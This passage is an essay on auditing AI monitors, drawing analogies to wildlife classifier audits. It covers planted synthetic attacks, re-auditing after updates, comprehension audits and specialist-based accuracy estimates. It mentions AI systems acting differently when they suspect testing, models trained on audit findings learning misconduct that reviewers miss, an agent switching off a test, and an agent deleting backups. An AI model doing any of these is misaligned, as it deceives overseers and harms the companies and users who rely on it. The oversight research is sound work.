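The best way to allocate labels also depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's accuracy with 200 labels, after grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they spread the labels equally across the groups, and 2.5 points when they matched the labels to the size of each group, because most answers were in a few large groups. Concentrating labels on a small, dangerous group is a good way to find serious misses but can make an estimate of the overall rate less accurate.

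#### Planting known cases

Companies can also test a monitor by giving it transcripts with known misconduct. Anthropic and OpenAI already use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might cause. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 planted cases, and people confirm 40 real cases among its flags, the best estimate is that there were 50 real cases and the monitor missed ten. This takes 100 planted transcripts, instead of people reading hundreds of thousands of real ones.

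As in a wildlife audit, the planted cases must be as hard to catch as the real ones. If they are easier, the monitor could miss 60 of 100 real cases without the test showing it. A modest random sample is still worth reading because it can turn up misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

Planting errors correctly is also difficult. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers altered an agent's records to break one rule and accidentally broke a second. Under their first answer key, an AI auditor was penalised for correctly reporting the second violation. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) describes a project that planted 69 errors in 47 synthetic care reports. Only 22 reports had a usable final review, and all 22 came from one batch. A company that plants cases has to track each one through every later filter, because a transcript that the monitor flags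 may still never reach a person.

### Repeating the audit after an update

A new version of a model can make different mistakes even if its overall accuracy stays the same. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. In the cheapest arrangement that reached 76% accuracy by passing some cases to people, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%.

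A hospital that replaced Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.4 and kept the old review rate would probably fall short of its target, even though nothing in the accuracy figures had suggested it would. Chatrath and colleagues chose each review policy on one set of cases and tested it on another, which is a good model for an audit after an update. But they compared systems at a single point in time, on prepared cases. Running blind human audits after every change to a model or its monitor would go further than their study did.

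Such a programme is harder to run than its wildlife equivalent because an AI company may change the model and the monitor in the same month, whereas updating a bird classifier doesn't change the birds. If flags then fall by half, the model may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more. Running a frozen copy of the old monitor helps staff tell which, as it does with bird classifiers, but they still need fresh human labels.

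Frequent updates also make it harder to build up evidence. A wildlife programme can pool four quarterly audits of the same classifier, but the auditing has to start again with each new model. A company that read 3,000 unflagged transcripts after each monthly update would spend 6,000 hours a year and still have only the loose limit of 0.1% for each version.

Companies also need to audit how they follow up on flags. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour. It expected them to catch blatant cases but said they might not reliably catch subtle ones.

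### Unaided practice and comprehension audits

Reviewers of AI output could lose skill in the same way as ecologists who stop identifying animals themselves. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Lin and colleagues for regular checks of what people understand without AI help, with a minimum level of understanding below which oversight becomes meaningless. Lin and colleagues don't say how an AI company would run these checks. One inexpensive option is to use the random blind audit as practice too, as it could be for ecologists, and to include planted cases that show reviewers what they missed.

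In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues went further and proposed comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research or engineering understand it. The work might be a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and may consist of hundreds of code changes. An independent auditor chooses the work, studies the code and results, and calls its contributors to a meeting at short notice.

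The meeting resembles a thesis defence. The contributors explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They need to understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed thoroughly, and to be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain a trained model's behaviour beyond what the field already knows. At least one contributor must be able to answer questions on each important point, and the auditor looks for signs that the team already had this understanding when it approved the work.

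The audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company pauses development of that work and the release of anything that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release systems. Contributors can appeal.

If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors also use warning signs, such as a drop in review comments, to choose what to examine. A company that passed all 17 audits could still have a failure rate of up to 16%, so the method is better at revealing a widespread loss of understanding than at confirming that there is no problem.

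The meeting is called at short notice partly to keep contributors from cramming. Auditors whose income depends on the company might be lenient, so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer that the company not be able to choose them. Individuals might also be blamed for a system they couldn't control, so the proposal makes understanding a collective duty and forbids the audits from affecting performance reviews. Rules like these are hard to enforce under commercial pressure, and no company had piloted the audits when the proposal appeared.

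A team could also pass a comprehension audit and still overlook a mistake. Someone may be able to explain a program's design very well without knowing that an agent switched off one of its tests. Planted errors can test whether people actually notice problems, whereas a comprehension audit only shows whether they are in a position to. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the audits to encourage more careful checking, because a 1996 experiment found that people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more carefully.

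### An AI system may adapt to the audit

An AI system may behave differently if it can tell that people are testing it, so good behaviour in a staged test is weaker evidence about ordinary use. Ecologists don't have this problem when they check a classifier, because although some animals avoid cameras, they don't react to the later check. AI models can also misjudge which situation they are in. The Next Web reports that in one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

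Reviewing a random sample of real work avoids part of this problem. If people draw the sample after the work is finished, the system can't behave well only in the transcripts they will read. Like an employee, it could still behave better overall because people review some of its work, but that is a useful effect of the review.

Training on audit findings creates a more serious problem. If developers penalise whatever misconduct reviewers find, the model may learn to behave well, or it may learn to misbehave in ways that reviewers don't recognise. Either would reduce the number of problems found in the next audit. Developers could keep some audits out of training so that at least part of the evidence is independent, but what they learn from those audits could still shape later models. An audit result therefore goes out of date sooner than a measurement of a bird classifier, and it should count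 for less after a round of training that used similar reviews.

### Average error and a single serious act

Many wildlife questions are about averages, so a survey can miss most of the calls and still give a useful answer, as the Scottish curlew recordings did. An AI monitor also has to catch individual serious failures, such as an agent deleting a company's backups, because catching most other problems doesn't prevent the harm from the one it misses.

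This contrast has exceptions. One missed bat roost can matter a great deal in a planning dispute, and some AI questions are about averages, such as how often a chatbot gives wrong advice. But when a single act could be disastrous, sampling shouldn't be the main defence. The alternative is to have people approve every action of certain kinds before it happens. If agents requested permission for 200 irreversible actions a day and each check took five minutes, the checks would take about 17 hours in total, which a few people could manage. Reviewers might start approving requests by habit, so the company would need to include test requests that they should refuse.

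Limits on what an agent can reach also reduce the harm from attacks that a monitor misses, even if no one ever notices them. Agarwal and colleagues say that containment and access permissions should stay in place alongside their protocol. An audit can help a company decide how much to rely on those limits. If the monitor misses half of the planted attacks, the company has to rely on them much more.

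### When no expert knows the answer

An experienced birdwatcher can usually name the bird in a clear recording, but scalable oversight also has to cover tasks for which nobody may know the right answer. A random sample is of little use if people can't label it. Researchers have suggested methods for such tasks, including debates between AI systems, but Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

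*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a method that relies on narrow specialists. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to say that it isn't a heart condition. The method applies to questions with *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one option.

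An AI system that answers correctly never chooses an option that a specialist has rightly ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the one the specialist ruled out is 1 / (*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy *A* is therefore

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options per question, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

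This estimate is noisier than one from ordinary labels, because an error of one percentage point in *q* becomes an error of three points in *A*. To get the same precision, researchers need 1 + (*K* − 2) / *A* times as many ruled-out options as ordinary labels. That is about 3.4 times as many in this example, but 71 times for a system that is right only 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

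Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on standard question sets, using small OpenAI models. The table shows estimates from 300 labels of each kind, or 120 of each for GPQA, a small set of difficult science questions. Each figure is an average over three runs, with the average estimated standard deviation in brackets.

| Questions | Accuracy on the full set | Estimate from correct answers | Estimate from ruled-out options |
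|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 64.2% (4.4) | 59.2% (9.4) |
| MATH (mathematics) | 44.2% | 47.6% (2.9) | 48.4% (7.7) |

The estimates from ruled-out options are close to the full-set figures, but with standard deviations this large, this is partly luck. Combining both kinds of label worked better. On MMLU-Pro, adding a larger set of ruled-out options to the 300 correct answers reduced the standard deviation from 2.4 to 1.8 points. Estimating from ruled-out options worked badly on 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where the model was seldom right. The estimate was 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points.

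Yin and colleagues also used these weak labels to guide programs that search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting agents outperformed manually designed ones on three sets of questions, so ruled-out options may help improve a system as well as measure it.

No specialists took part in this work. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from existing answer keys, so the labels were always right. Real specialists would sometimes rule out the correct answer. If 5% of the ruled-out options in the four-option example were really correct, the estimate for a system with 85% accuracy would fall to 73%. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling noisy labels but did not test them in this setting.

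The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer, and open-ended research rarely comes with one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some problems can be put in this form. When a large piece of software fails, for instance, the engineers responsible for each component could say whether the bug is in theirs. But if there are four components and the bug is in none of them, every engineer will correctly rule out their own. An AI system that always blames one of the four would be wrong every time, but the formula would estimate its accuracy at 25%.
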